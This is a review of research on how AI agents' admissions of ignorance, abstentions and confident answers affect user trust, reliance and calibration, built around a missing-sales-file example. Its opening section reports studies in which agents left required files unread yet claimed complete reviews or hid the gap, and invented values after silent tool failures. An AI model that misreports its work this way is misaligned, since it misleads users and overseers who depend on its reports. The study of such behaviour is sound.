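# How admitting limits, compared with answering confidently, affects trust in AI agents

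## Limitation statements, confident answers and how trust is measured

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a user by reading files, searching the web and operating other software. Agents often cannot open a file, lack a tool or do not know a fact that a task requires. The agent can then make a limitation statement, meaning any statement that it does not know, cannot access or cannot do something relevant to the request. Or it can give a confident answer, meaning a definite answer without stated doubt. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study how each choice affects users' satisfaction, their view of the agent's competence and honesty, and their readiness to act on the answer.

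Suppose that a manager asks an agent for last month's total sales. The figures are in four files, one for each regional branch. The agent reads the files for the north, south and east, which add up to $412,000, but it cannot open the file for the west. It could reply in any of these ways:

- "Total sales last month were $412,000."
- "I'm not sure, but total sales last month were probably around $412,000."
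- "The north, south and east branches sold $412,000. I couldn't open the file for the west branch, so this is not the full total."
- "I can't answer that."

The confident total is false unless the west branch sold nothing, and the manager cannot tell this from the reply. The reply that begins "I'm not sure" is a hedged answer, one that comes with a statement of doubt. It puts the manager on guard but gives no hint of the cause, so the manager might suspect a rounding error when a whole branch is missing. The partial total is correct for the other three branches and comes with a note that the west branch is missing, so the manager can phone that branch and add its figure. "I can't answer that" is an abstention, which means the agent gives no answer because it does not know the answer. It does not mislead the manager, but it leaves out the correct total for three of the four branches.

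Agents often fail to disclose that their work is incomplete. In the scenarios of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In most of those incomplete runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model), they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. An agent may give such an answer without concealing anything. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) traces most made-up values to tools that fail without signalling it, and finds that an agent that receives an explicit failure message reports it honestly.

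Besides giving one of the four replies, an agent could ask for the missing information and wait, which here would mean asking the manager to send the file again. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents' behaviour, includes this option. Vague wording makes other replies hard to classify. "Based on available information, sales were $412,000" is literally true, but a manager would probably take it for the full total. Under the labelling rules of *MCAIR* (2026), a method for detecting unfaithful reports by agents, such a reply is unfaithful unless it explains that the required source was unavailable.

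### Kinds of limitation statement

The unreadable sales file is an access limit, a limit on what the agent can reach or do. A knowledge limit is a fact that the agent does not know or cannot establish, such as next month's sales. The manager can often remove an access limit by sending the file again, but can do little about a fact that nobody knows. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) listed four causes for missing information alone: the event happened after the model's training data ends, nobody knows the answer, the answer exists but was not in the training data, or the user left out something necessary. They found that some requests fit several categories and stopped trying to make the categories mutually exclusive.

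Incomplete data is an awkward case because the agent has some relevant facts. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of when models should decline to answer from supplied documents, includes a question about a company's average salary when the documents give salaries for only two of its fifty employees. The data for the sales total is also incomplete, but the agent has three quarters of the files, and a partial sum is still useful.

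In a policy refusal, unlike an abstention, the agent declines because a rule forbids the request, for instance because the manager has no clearance for the west branch's figures. Many papers call both "refusal", and agents blur the difference too by saying "I can't" in either case. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort replies that do not comply by the reason given: a lack of capability, a rule, the wrongness of the request, or no reason at all. "I can't answer that" gives no reason, so the manager cannot tell whether a file is broken or a permission is missing. Drawing on research into human conversation, they argue that the reason also assigns responsibility. Inability places it on the speaker, a rule places it on an outside authority, and a moral objection places it on the person who asked. They applied the scheme to harmful requests, so extending it to locked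 sales files is an analogy, though a plausible one.

A standing disclaimer is a fixed notice, such as "this assistant can make mistakes", that the interface shows with every answer. The manager would see it under both the false total and a correct total from all four files, so it does not help to tell them apart. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that communicating limits takes more than low confidence, generic disclaimers or occasional abstention. They say the system should also explain what the user ought to do about the limit. "Send me the west branch's figure and I'll add it" would meet that standard. Their argument rests on philosophical work about when a source deserves belief, and whether users like such statements is a separate, empirical question.

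### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the research on trust in AI takes its terms from a model of trust between people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense is an attitude, such as the manager's willingness to put the agent's figure of $412,000 in the monthly report unchecked. Reliance is behaviour, such as actually putting the figure in the report. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, namely whether it deserves the trust.

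People can rely on an AI agent even when they have little trust in it. A manager who thinks poorly of the agent may still use its figure because the report is due in ten minutes. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed low trust in AI ("It's terrible at math") but still relied on it heavily, partly because no human expert was available at two in the morning.

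Users cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they form an impression of it. Mayer and colleagues divided that impression into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means the skills that give someone influence in a particular domain. It does not automatically carry over to other domains, so one may trust a colleague with the accounts but not with an important client. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the perception that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable, and it is strengthened when the other party's actions match their words. Research on AI often refers to perceived ability as perceived competence. Perceived integrity is the user's judgment of the agent's honesty and principles.

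Mayer and colleagues held that each part can vary independently of the others, and a limitation statement may well raise one while lowering another. An agent that admits it could not open the west branch's file looks less able than one that produced a total, especially because people tend to read confidence as a sign of competence. But the admission is also evidence of integrity, because the agent accurately reports what it did even though the truth is unflattering. The model does not determine which effect is larger. The two answers also differ in when they reveal the problem. A manager who reads the admission learns of the failure at once, whereas one who reads the confident total sees no failure or dishonesty, at least until the west branch sends in its own figure.

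A general-purpose agent that takes actions can show ability without integrity, for instance by writing a good email but sending it without permission, as Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) point out in *Assistant or Actor?*. They had 20 students use such an agent for five everyday tasks. The students' trust varied from task to task, so one overall trust score for an agent may average quite different judgments.

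### How studies measure trust

Researchers most often measure trust with rating scales, on which participants mark how far they agree with statements about an agent after using it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for AI use, describes a twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters changed how trustworthy the system was. Some questionnaires separate trusting beliefs, such as thinking an agent is honest, from trusting intentions, such as wanting to use it again. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on hedged medical answers, used six statements to measure beliefs about the system and four to measure the desire to use it. The researchers measured the two separately because earlier work had found that an AI system's expressed confidence could affect them differently.

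The usual behavioural measure of trust is agreement, meaning how often participants give the same answer as the agent after seeing its answer. A match does not prove reliance, since the participant might have reached the same answer alone. Kim and colleagues therefore included a group that never saw the AI's answers. That group's answers still matched the AI's on about 58% of the yes-or-no questions, compared with 81% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

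Other studies ask participants for an answer before showing the advice. They can then count how often people switch answers. For numerical answers, they can calculate the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the first guess and the advice. A manager who guesses $500,000, sees $412,000 and settles on $456,000 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that such measures fit language models poorly, because a user can accept one part of a long reply and reject another. The manager might keep the $412,000 but ignore the agent's claim that it is the full total.

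Users' reports of checking sources can differ from their behaviour. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues said on 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, that they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources, but they clicked a link on only 31% to 35%. Some had apparently read just the titles. Using records of everyday chats, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sorted users' next messages into accepting, checking and challenging, and found that 28.7% of 368,644 relevant replies checked or challenged the answer. A user who opened another website and found the answer sound, but didn't mention it in the chat, would still count as accepting it.

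Trust rating scales predict reliance only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. People with higher scores also used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). An experiment that reports only higher trust ratings therefore doesn't show what users would do or whether it would benefit them.

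### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibration

Over-reliance means following the agent when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose an agent gets seven of ten yes-or-no questions right, and a user follows it on nine, including all three it got wrong. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers the user followed, here 3 of 3, or 100%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right answers the user rejected, here 1 of 7, or about 14%. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses the same split for AI-written drafts, measuring over-reliance on the drafts that contain errors and under-reliance on the error-free ones.

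The user in this example agrees with the agent 90% of the time and ends up with six correct answers. Other users of the same agent might behave as follows.

| User's behaviour | Agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows nine answers, including all the wrong ones | 9 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 6 of 10 |
| Follows every answer | 10 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 10 |
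| Follows five right answers and one wrong one | 6 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 10 |
| Follows only the right answers | 7 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Follows no answers | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 10 |

The users who get the best results agree with the agent less often than those who follow it almost blindly. Reducing agreement from 90% to 60% can improve a user's answers, but reducing it to zero ruins them. More trust is therefore better only where the agent is right, and a limitation statement that lowers trust may help or harm the user, depending on which answers it leads them to doubt. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that under-reliance can be just as harmful.

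Published rates can be hard to compare because studies don't all use the same denominator. Raees and Papangelis divide by the number of questions on which the user's first answer differed from the agent's. Suppose the user who followed nine answers had first disagreed with the agent on five questions, two where the agent was wrong and three where it was right. The same final answers then give an over-reliance rate of 2 in 5, or 40%, and an under-reliance rate of 1 in 5, or 20%. The agent's third wrong answer doesn't count as over-reliance because the user had made the same mistake unaided.

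Users can tell right answers from wrong ones more easily if the agent hedges mainly on the wrong ones. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated agent gives with 70% confidence are correct. An agent can hedge a great deal and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose the agent with seven right answers out of ten hedges on three, and the user rejects those three and follows the rest. If the hedged answers are the three wrong ones, the user gets all ten questions right. If they are three of the right ones, the user gets only four, although the number of hedges and the 70% agreement are the same.

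## What people infer from confidence and from admitted ignorance

Few users know how often an agent is right when it sounds sure, so they have to judge it by its manner, as they would a financial adviser or a witness whose record they don't know. Psychologists studied this problem with human advisers well before chatbots became common. Their experiments help explain why admitting ignorance can make an adviser seem both less competent and more honest.

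### Confident advisers and their errors

People tend to assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often, a rule of thumb psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. An overconfident adviser might give each of ten stocks a 95% chance of rising when only seven of them do. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence affected how knowledgeable they thought the advisers were and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls they thought each had made.

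Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy is often reasonable. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that when earlier experiments let advisers sound as sure as they felt, the confident ones were often more accurate. But the link can be weak, and many professional advisers have a reason to sound surer than they are, because they earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is right.

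A confident adviser's advantage can reverse once people learn of the adviser's errors. Tenney and colleagues (2007) gave participants hypothetical eyewitness testimony and found that a mistake badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but hurt a hesitant one's much less. They later explained this with a "presumption of calibration", meaning that people assume an adviser's confidence matches the adviser's accuracy until they get evidence against it. Before people have such evidence, this account and the confidence heuristic both predict that they will trust the confident adviser more.

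Sah and colleagues tested both accounts with 184 people, mostly students, who could win $100 prizes for accuracy. Participants estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to 14 ten-pound bands. They then saw a fictional adviser's best guess and confidence level, and could revise their own estimate. Each participant had one of four advisers, two of them confident (95% sure on average) and two unsure (30% on average). In each pair, one adviser was right about all of the first five photographs and the other was wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight after each of those five. Accurate advisers gained from showing confidence, but participants gave low credibility ratings to the confident adviser who was repeatedly wrong.

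Errors should hurt the confident adviser more because they are harder to reconcile with what that adviser claimed. A well-calibrated adviser who is 95% sure of each answer will get five in a row wrong about three times in ten million, while one who is 30% sure will do so about 17% of the time. Five straight misses therefore show that the first adviser was almost certainly overconfident, but they are consistent with the second adviser's stated confidence. The experiment was an extreme test. A single miss in five would have been weak evidence of overconfidence, because even a well-calibrated adviser who is 95% sure misses at least once in about 23% of such runs.

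In their second study, Sah and colleagues made feedback unavailable or charged for it, and confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying data on the adviser's performance. In the sales example, the agent's confident total likewise makes the manager less likely to phone the west branch and discover the missing sales. An agent can lose trust for false confidence only if someone discovers its errors, and the false confidence makes that less likely. Whether users treat a known error by an AI agent as they treat one by a person is a separate question.

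### Doubt about the world and doubt about oneself

An adviser can say that an outcome is uncertain without sounding unsure of the advice. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain may be confident in that figure, whereas one who says "I'm not sure, but it will probably rain" expresses doubt about their own judgement. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, that tested reactions to both kinds of uncertainty. People rated advisers who said they were not sure below confident ones. But they did not penalise advisers for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one event more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

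If the west branch usually sells between $100,000 and $150,000 a month, the sales agent could use this distinction by reporting that total sales were probably between $512,000 and $562,000, depending on the missing file. This range is less precise than a single figure, but the agent can give it without sounding hesitant, whereas "I'm not sure, but probably around $412,000" would be both hesitant and wrong.

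The effect of doubt also depends on who expresses it. In *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) found that experts persuaded consumers more when they expressed some uncertainty, while people without expertise persuaded more when they sounded certain. Their explanation is that readers expect experts to be sure and amateurs to be unsure, so a mismatch surprises them and makes them pay closer attention to the message. That attention should help an adviser only if the adviser's reasons are good. An agent that users regard as an expert might therefore gain from admitting doubt about a well-supported answer, but not about a poorly supported one.

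Some people may not follow the confidence heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference vanished when the situation was highly certain, which makes sense because an expert has no reason to hedge about something predictable. By contrast, Price and Stone had found that students with a greater need for cognition, meaning a taste for effortful thinking, leaned more towards the overconfident adviser. The findings need not conflict, because enjoying thought is a different trait from stopping to question a first impression. Still, they make it risky to assume that thoughtful users will always think better of an agent for admitting doubt.

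### Humble scientists

Research on advisers mostly varies how sure someone is about a particular answer. Newer research examines how people see someone with intellectual humility, a general awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs might be limited or wrong. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,034 participants in total. In the first, 298 people rated scientists in general. Those who saw scientists as humbler also tended to see them as more trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.62. The correlation was stronger for integrity (0.62) than for expertise (0.47).

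A correlation cannot show that humility causes trust, so Koetke and colleagues ran experiments in their next three studies. In one, 317 people read an article about Susan Moore, a fictional scientist working on treatments for long COVID. In the humble version, a colleague described Moore as "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In the arrogant version, the colleague called her "not afraid to assert what she knows". A neutral version left out such cues. On a seven-point scale of trustworthiness, the humble Moore scored 6.43, the neutral one 6.17 and the arrogant one 5.62. The gap between humble and neutral was not statistically significant. Belief in her research averaged 4.85, 5.00 and 4.45, in the same order. Arrogance clearly lowered both ratings, while humility made little difference compared with the neutral version.

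Humility raised the rated trustworthiness of a psychologist who studied conversation across political divides, from 5.98 in the neutral version to 6.46 in the humble one. It did not significantly raise belief in the findings or the intention to follow the advice. In a study of a climate scientist, which had no neutral version, 36% of readers of the humble version asked for information on switching to a plant-rich diet, compared with 21% of readers of the arrogant one. Koetke and colleagues suggest that people already assume scientists are fairly humble, which would explain why arrogance hurts a scientist's credibility more than humility improves it.

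These articles told readers that a scientist was humble, whereas the fifth study tested humility shown in an interview. In a sample matched to the US census, 679 people each read one of four interviews about the benefits of taking a break from social media. In the first, the scientist showed personal humility, for instance by revising earlier beliefs and sharing credit. In the second, the scientist described limits of the study's methods, and in the third, limits of its results. The fourth was neutral.

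| Interview | Trustworthiness of the scientist | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Personal humility | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

Readers rated the scientist who described limits of the results as the most trustworthy, but they believed the research least after reading that interview. The differences in trustworthiness were not quite statistically significant, perhaps because every average was already above six out of seven. Both interviews about the study's limits significantly reduced belief in the research compared with the neutral interview. Ratings of the scientist's expertise did not differ significantly between interviews, so readers did not seem to think that a scientist who admits limits is less able.

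Koetke and colleagues describe the loss of belief as a backfire, which it is for a scientist who wants people to act on the findings. But it may be an improvement for readers, who have good reason to believe a result a little less when they learn it might not generalise. An agent's statement that "I couldn't open the file for the west branch" resembles the interviews about methods and results more than the one about personal humility. By analogy, it should lower the manager's belief in the sales total, which is appropriate because the total is incomplete, without doing much harm to their opinion of the agent.

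*Intellectual Humility in the Eyes of Others* (2026), a review of this literature, also concludes that perceived humility improves how people evaluate experts and others, but that high humility can backfire under some conditions. It calls for more research on authenticity, identity and culture. Authenticity may matter a lot for AI, because a user who thinks a company scripted an agent's modesty has little reason to give the agent credit for it.

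### Two inferences from one admission

When an agent replies "I don't know", a user can draw two conclusions, and both can be correct. The first is that the agent knows less than the user thought. The second is that its other answers are more reliable, because an agent that admits ignorance on one question is presumably not guessing on the rest.

Suppose that the user thinks the agent is one of two kinds. A selective agent answers only when it has good grounds, and is right on 95% of the questions it answers. An agent that always answers is right on 70%. If the user considers the two equally likely, the expected accuracy of the agent's answers is halfway between them:

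0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

Now the agent says "I don't know" once. An agent that always answers would never say that, so this one must be selective. The user should now expect 95% of its answers to be right.

Suppose also that the selective agent declines to answer 30% of questions. Out of 100 questions, it answers 70 and gets 66.5 of them right on average, while the agent that always answers gets 70 right. The admission lowers the number of right answers the user expects per 100 questions from 68.25 to 66.5, so the agent does know slightly less than the user thought. But the expected number of wrong answers falls much more, from 16.75 to 3.5.

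In this example, a run of confident answers is also informative. A selective agent would answer five questions in a row only 17% of the time, so if the agent answers all five, the chance that it is selective falls from 50% to about 14%. The expected accuracy of its next answer drops to about 74%. This assumes that the user has not found out which of the five answers were right. A user who reasoned this way would grow more suspicious with each confident answer, whereas the confidence heuristic leads people to become more trusting.

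In the example, only one kind of agent ever admits ignorance, but relaxing that assumption a little does not change the result much. If the agent that usually answers everything also says "I don't know" on 3% of questions, an admission is still ten times as likely to come from the selective agent, and the expected accuracy rises to about 93%.

An admission of ignorance can also lower the accuracy a user should expect, because weak agents make admissions too. Suppose a third kind of agent says "I don't know" to 60% of questions and is right on only 60% of those it answers. If all three kinds are equally likely at first and the agent with the 70% record never abstains, the user starts with an expected accuracy of 75%. After one "I don't know", the weak agent is twice as likely as the selective one, because it makes twice as many admissions, and expected accuracy falls to about 72%. The admission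 is a reason to trust the agent's other answers more only if the user has reason to think that the agent abstains on the questions it would be likely to get wrong.

The question itself can supply such a reason. An agent that admits it does not know next month's sales shows good judgment, since nobody knows them, but one that admits it does not know the capital of France makes the user wonder what else it does not know. Feedback can also help, as the participants who saw the true weights could judge when an adviser's confidence was deserved. However, none of the experiments on human advisers above tests whether admitting ignorance on one question makes people more likely to believe the adviser's other answers. Finding out whether users draw that inference about AI requires experiments with agents that abstain.

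### What differs when the adviser is a machine

People may judge a machine to be more confident than a person who behaves the same way. In the first experiment in Colombatto and Fleming's *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), 113 people watched another agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they estimated the agent's confidence from 0 to 100. They believed they were watching a person in some blocks and a robot in others, but the same statistical model generated both sets of choices, so accuracy and speed were equivalent. Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

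The researchers then varied the timing, the description of the machine and the task.

| Task and description of the machine | Perceived confidence of the person | Perceived confidence of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern; a robot with human-like timing | 45.7 | 54.2 |
| Finding a faint pattern; a robot with fast, regular timing | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| Finding a faint pattern; a "computer algorithm" | 48.0 | 56.8 |
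| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population; an algorithm | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| Naming the emotion on a face; an algorithm | 70.3 | 69.9 |

The gap was largest for finding patterns, smaller for general knowledge and absent overall for emotions. That order would make sense if people judge a machine's confidence by how good they think machines are at the task. Colombatto and Fleming tested this by showing 57 participants two algorithms, one right on 79% of trials and the other on 54%, then secretly setting both to 65% accuracy. Participants still rated the algorithm with the better record as more confident, at 59 compared with 55. The difference is modest, but it shows that believing an algorithm is more accurate can be enough to make identical behaviour look more confident.

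In a separate experiment on advice-taking, participants made their own choice about the images, saw another agent's choice and could then switch. They switched on about 30% of the trials where the two disagreed, and more often when they thought the advice came from an algorithm. In the experiments on patterns and general knowledge, people also rated the machine as more competent and more trustworthy than the equally accurate person. People who attributed more confidence to an agent tended to rate it higher on both qualities, but these correlations do not show that perceived confidence caused the trust.

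Participants also thought that faster choices were more confident, and in the first experiment this effect was about a quarter stronger for the robot than for the person. Speed is a sensible cue among people, because someone who knows an answer usually gives it faster than someone who has to work it out, but a language model can produce a false statement as quickly as a true one. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that a system could detect when a fast reply is likely to look more certain than it should, and warn the user. Their agents responded within seconds, however, so the results don't show how people interpret an AI agent that works for ten minutes before replying, which might look hesitant or thorough.

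A colleague who is guessing may reveal doubt without meaning to, by pausing, frowning or letting their voice rise at the end of a sentence. An agent's written output usually contains no such signals, so users have to rely more on what they already believe about AI and on the agent's explicit statements of doubt.

Asking an agent how sure it is may not show users how reliable it is, because its stated confidence can differ greatly from its performance. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports an experiment in which a Gemini model guessed what sketches showed. The model predicted that it would get about 10 of 20 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4 right. Newer models may do better.

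These results suggest that people presume a scientist is humble unless the scientist behaves arrogantly, but presume a machine is confident, at least on tasks where they expect machines to do well. An AI answer with no stated doubt may therefore seem more confident than the same words from a person. If so, an admission of limits from an AI has more misplaced confidence to correct, but it also departs further from what users expected and may disappoint them more. This evidence is indirect, because the participants watched robots and algorithms make simple choices, while a chatbot that writes whole paragraphs gives users many other signs to interpret.

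### Competence and warmth

A limitation statement can make an agent seem less competent, and designers might hope to make up for this with a friendly tone. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of competence and warmth. The researchers instructed a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal competence and warmth, in all nine combinations. The 58 people in this part of the study talked to it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated it on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

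Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.31 points and ratings of usefulness by 3.02. The same change in warmth raised them by 0.60 and 0.53. Warmth had a much larger effect than competence on how human the chatbot seemed, and the effect of competence was not significant. A sympathetic apology is therefore unlikely to restore much of the trust an agent loses by appearing incapable.

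Most of the trust gained from competence, 1.97 points, came between the minimal and medium levels, while the step from medium to maximal added just 0.34. An admission of ignorance therefore would not necessarily lower trust by two points. An agent that is plainly good at its job might lose little by admitting one gap, whereas one that already looks barely capable could lose much more. This is an extrapolation, since Kadambi and colleagues did not test limitation statements.

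The chatbot's instructions also included confidence in the definition of competence, along with intelligence, efficiency and skill. The most competent version may therefore have sounded surer as well as giving better answers, and the trust ratings cannot separate the two effects. The definition of warmth included sincerity and trustworthiness, so the comparison does not cleanly separate ability from integrity either. That would require an agent that gives equally good answers throughout but varies in whether it admits what it doesn't know.

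## Saying "I don't know" instead of answering

When an agent says "I don't know," the user gets nothing to act on, so this is the simplest case for measuring how much trust an agent loses by admitting ignorance. The loss depends on what the agent would have said instead, which might have been a correct answer, a false one, or loosely related facts that sound like an answer.

### An adviser that doesn't know

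In an experiment published in 2023, 363 British adults each watched a video in which a person asked a virtual agent eight questions about running shoes. The agent had an animated face and spoke aloud. The video had three versions, which differed only in how the agent replied to four of the questions. In the first, the agent said "I do not know" and stopped. In the second, it said "I do not know" and then talked about related matters. In the third, it talked about the same matters without saying that it didn't know.

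On a ten-point scale, viewers rated the agent's service an average of 6.22 in the first version, 6.54 in the second and 6.90 in the third. Only the difference between the first and third was statistically significant, and it was fairly small, at a little over a third of a standard deviation.

The first and third versions differ both in whether the agent admitted ignorance and in how much it said. The second version, which combined the admission with related talk, helps separate these effects. Adding the talk to the admission raised the rating by 0.32, and then removing the admission raised it by another 0.36. Neither increase was significant, but with about 121 viewers per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 or more. It is therefore evidence that a curt "I do not know" lowers ratings, but it can't establish whether the admission or the missing information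 caused the drop.

The agent in the third version knew no more than the others, and it avoided the four questions by talking about related topics. Viewers still scored its ability to answer at 7.02 out of ten, significantly higher than the 5.88 they gave the agent that offered the same information after admitting it didn't know. The admission drew attention to a lack of knowledge that many viewers otherwise overlooked.

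A mediation analysis, which estimates how much one judgment affects another through a third, suggests why the ratings fell. Viewers who thought the agent could answer more of the questions also found it more competent, more useful and better to learn from. Each of these judgments accounted for roughly a fifth of the link between perceived ability to answer and the service rating.

Viewers who thought the agent was open about the gaps in its knowledge rated its service more highly. But viewers who thought it answered fewer questions did not see it as significantly more open, so perceived openness barely offset the loss of perceived competence. The same people gave all these ratings at the same time, so the correlations between them don't prove that lower perceived competence caused the lower service ratings.

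Viewers also had little reason to value the admission, because the alternative was harmless chat about shoes. Abstaining is useful mainly because it avoids errors, and testing whether users appreciate that requires an agent that sometimes makes errors.

### Abstentions compared with false answers

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 American adults each evaluate 18 replies to questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. The replies included correct answers, hallucinations (plausible but false statements produced by a language model) and abstentions, which the researchers call refusals.

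One question was whether lawyers in the United States can lie on a client's behalf. The correct reply was that strict ethical rules forbid it, and the hallucination was that lawyers may exaggerate details if it helps the case. The abstention was "I'm unable to answer that question." The researchers prepared the replies in advance and rotated the three types across questions, so subject matter should not explain differences in the ratings.

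Of the five groups, one saw no abstentions, two saw two abstentions each, and two saw four each. In each pair of groups, one saw abstentions without a reason and the other saw abstentions with a reason, which was either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The remaining replies were split equally between correct answers and hallucinations. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

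| Group | Correct answers | Hallucinations | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | none shown |
| Two abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two abstentions, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four abstentions, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw abstentions, people were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with abstentions. They rated bare abstentions close to the bottom of the scale.

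On a five-point accuracy scale, participants rated correct answers about 3.9 and hallucinations about 3.1, so on average they noticed a difference. Since 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, the average hallucination seemed doubtful to them rather than plainly false. The experiment therefore shows that people are more satisfied with a doubtful answer, which might be right and gives them something to check, than with no answer. It doesn't show that they would prefer an answer they know to be wrong.

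The task may have made abstentions look worse than they would in ordinary use. Participants had not chosen the questions and lost nothing by believing a false answer. They had also been told that the study was about how well people judge the accuracy of AI-written text, and an abstention gave them nothing to judge. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together might well prefer "I'm unable to answer that question" to a guess.

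The abstentions in this experiment also replaced as many correct answers as false ones, whereas a well-designed agent would abstain mostly where it would otherwise be wrong. Average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.38 in the group without abstentions and 3.21 in the group that saw two with reasons. If those two abstentions had replaced only hallucinations, and the ratings for each type of reply had stayed the same, the average would have been:

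(9 × 3.77 + 7 × 2.99 + 2 × 1.91) / 18 = 3.26

Even an agent that said "I don't know" only when it would have been wrong would score slightly lower than one that always answered. This is a problem for developers who train agents on user ratings.

### Reasons and repeated abstentions

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91 when participants saw two of them. When they saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional abstention more acceptable but can't make up for repeated ones.

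Repeated wording is another possible explanation. The experiment used only two reasons for abstaining, so people who saw two abstentions read each reason once, while those who saw four read each reason twice. A stock phrase may sound less sincere the second time. The reasons were also vague. "Insufficient relevant information" doesn't tell users what is missing or where they might find it. A reason specific to the question might keep its effect for longer.

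The reasons had no significant effect on how confident participants thought the AI was when it abstained, so they did not work by making it seem surer of itself. They also improved participants' general attitude to abstentions. When participants rated six statements at the end, such as "I find it frustrating when AI systems refuse to answer," those who had seen reasons were less negative by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. This benefit did not depend significantly on whether they had seen two abstentions or four.

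In the experiment, the AI abstained on 11% or 22% of questions, but some models abstain far more often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test of factual questions in which one version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly declined 57% of the questions that had answers. The experiment doesn't show how users would react to an agent that fails to answer half their questions.

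### How abstentions affect opinions of the whole system

Although participants disliked the individual abstentions, their opinion of the AI as a whole hardly changed. After the 18 replies, they rated it on 13 items covering competence, trustworthiness, warmth, usefulness and their intention to use it again. On a five-point scale, the AI that never abstained averaged 0.09 points higher than the four versions that did. This difference was not significant. Given the margin of error, abstaining could have changed the rating by anything from a drop of about 0.3 points to a rise of 0.1, so a small loss is possible but a large one is unlikely.

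This result can't show whether abstaining made the AI seem less competent but more honest, because the researchers combined all 13 items into one score after finding that they rose and fell together. Also, half of the definite answers in every group were false, and those errors may have influenced people's overall opinion more than a few abstentions did.

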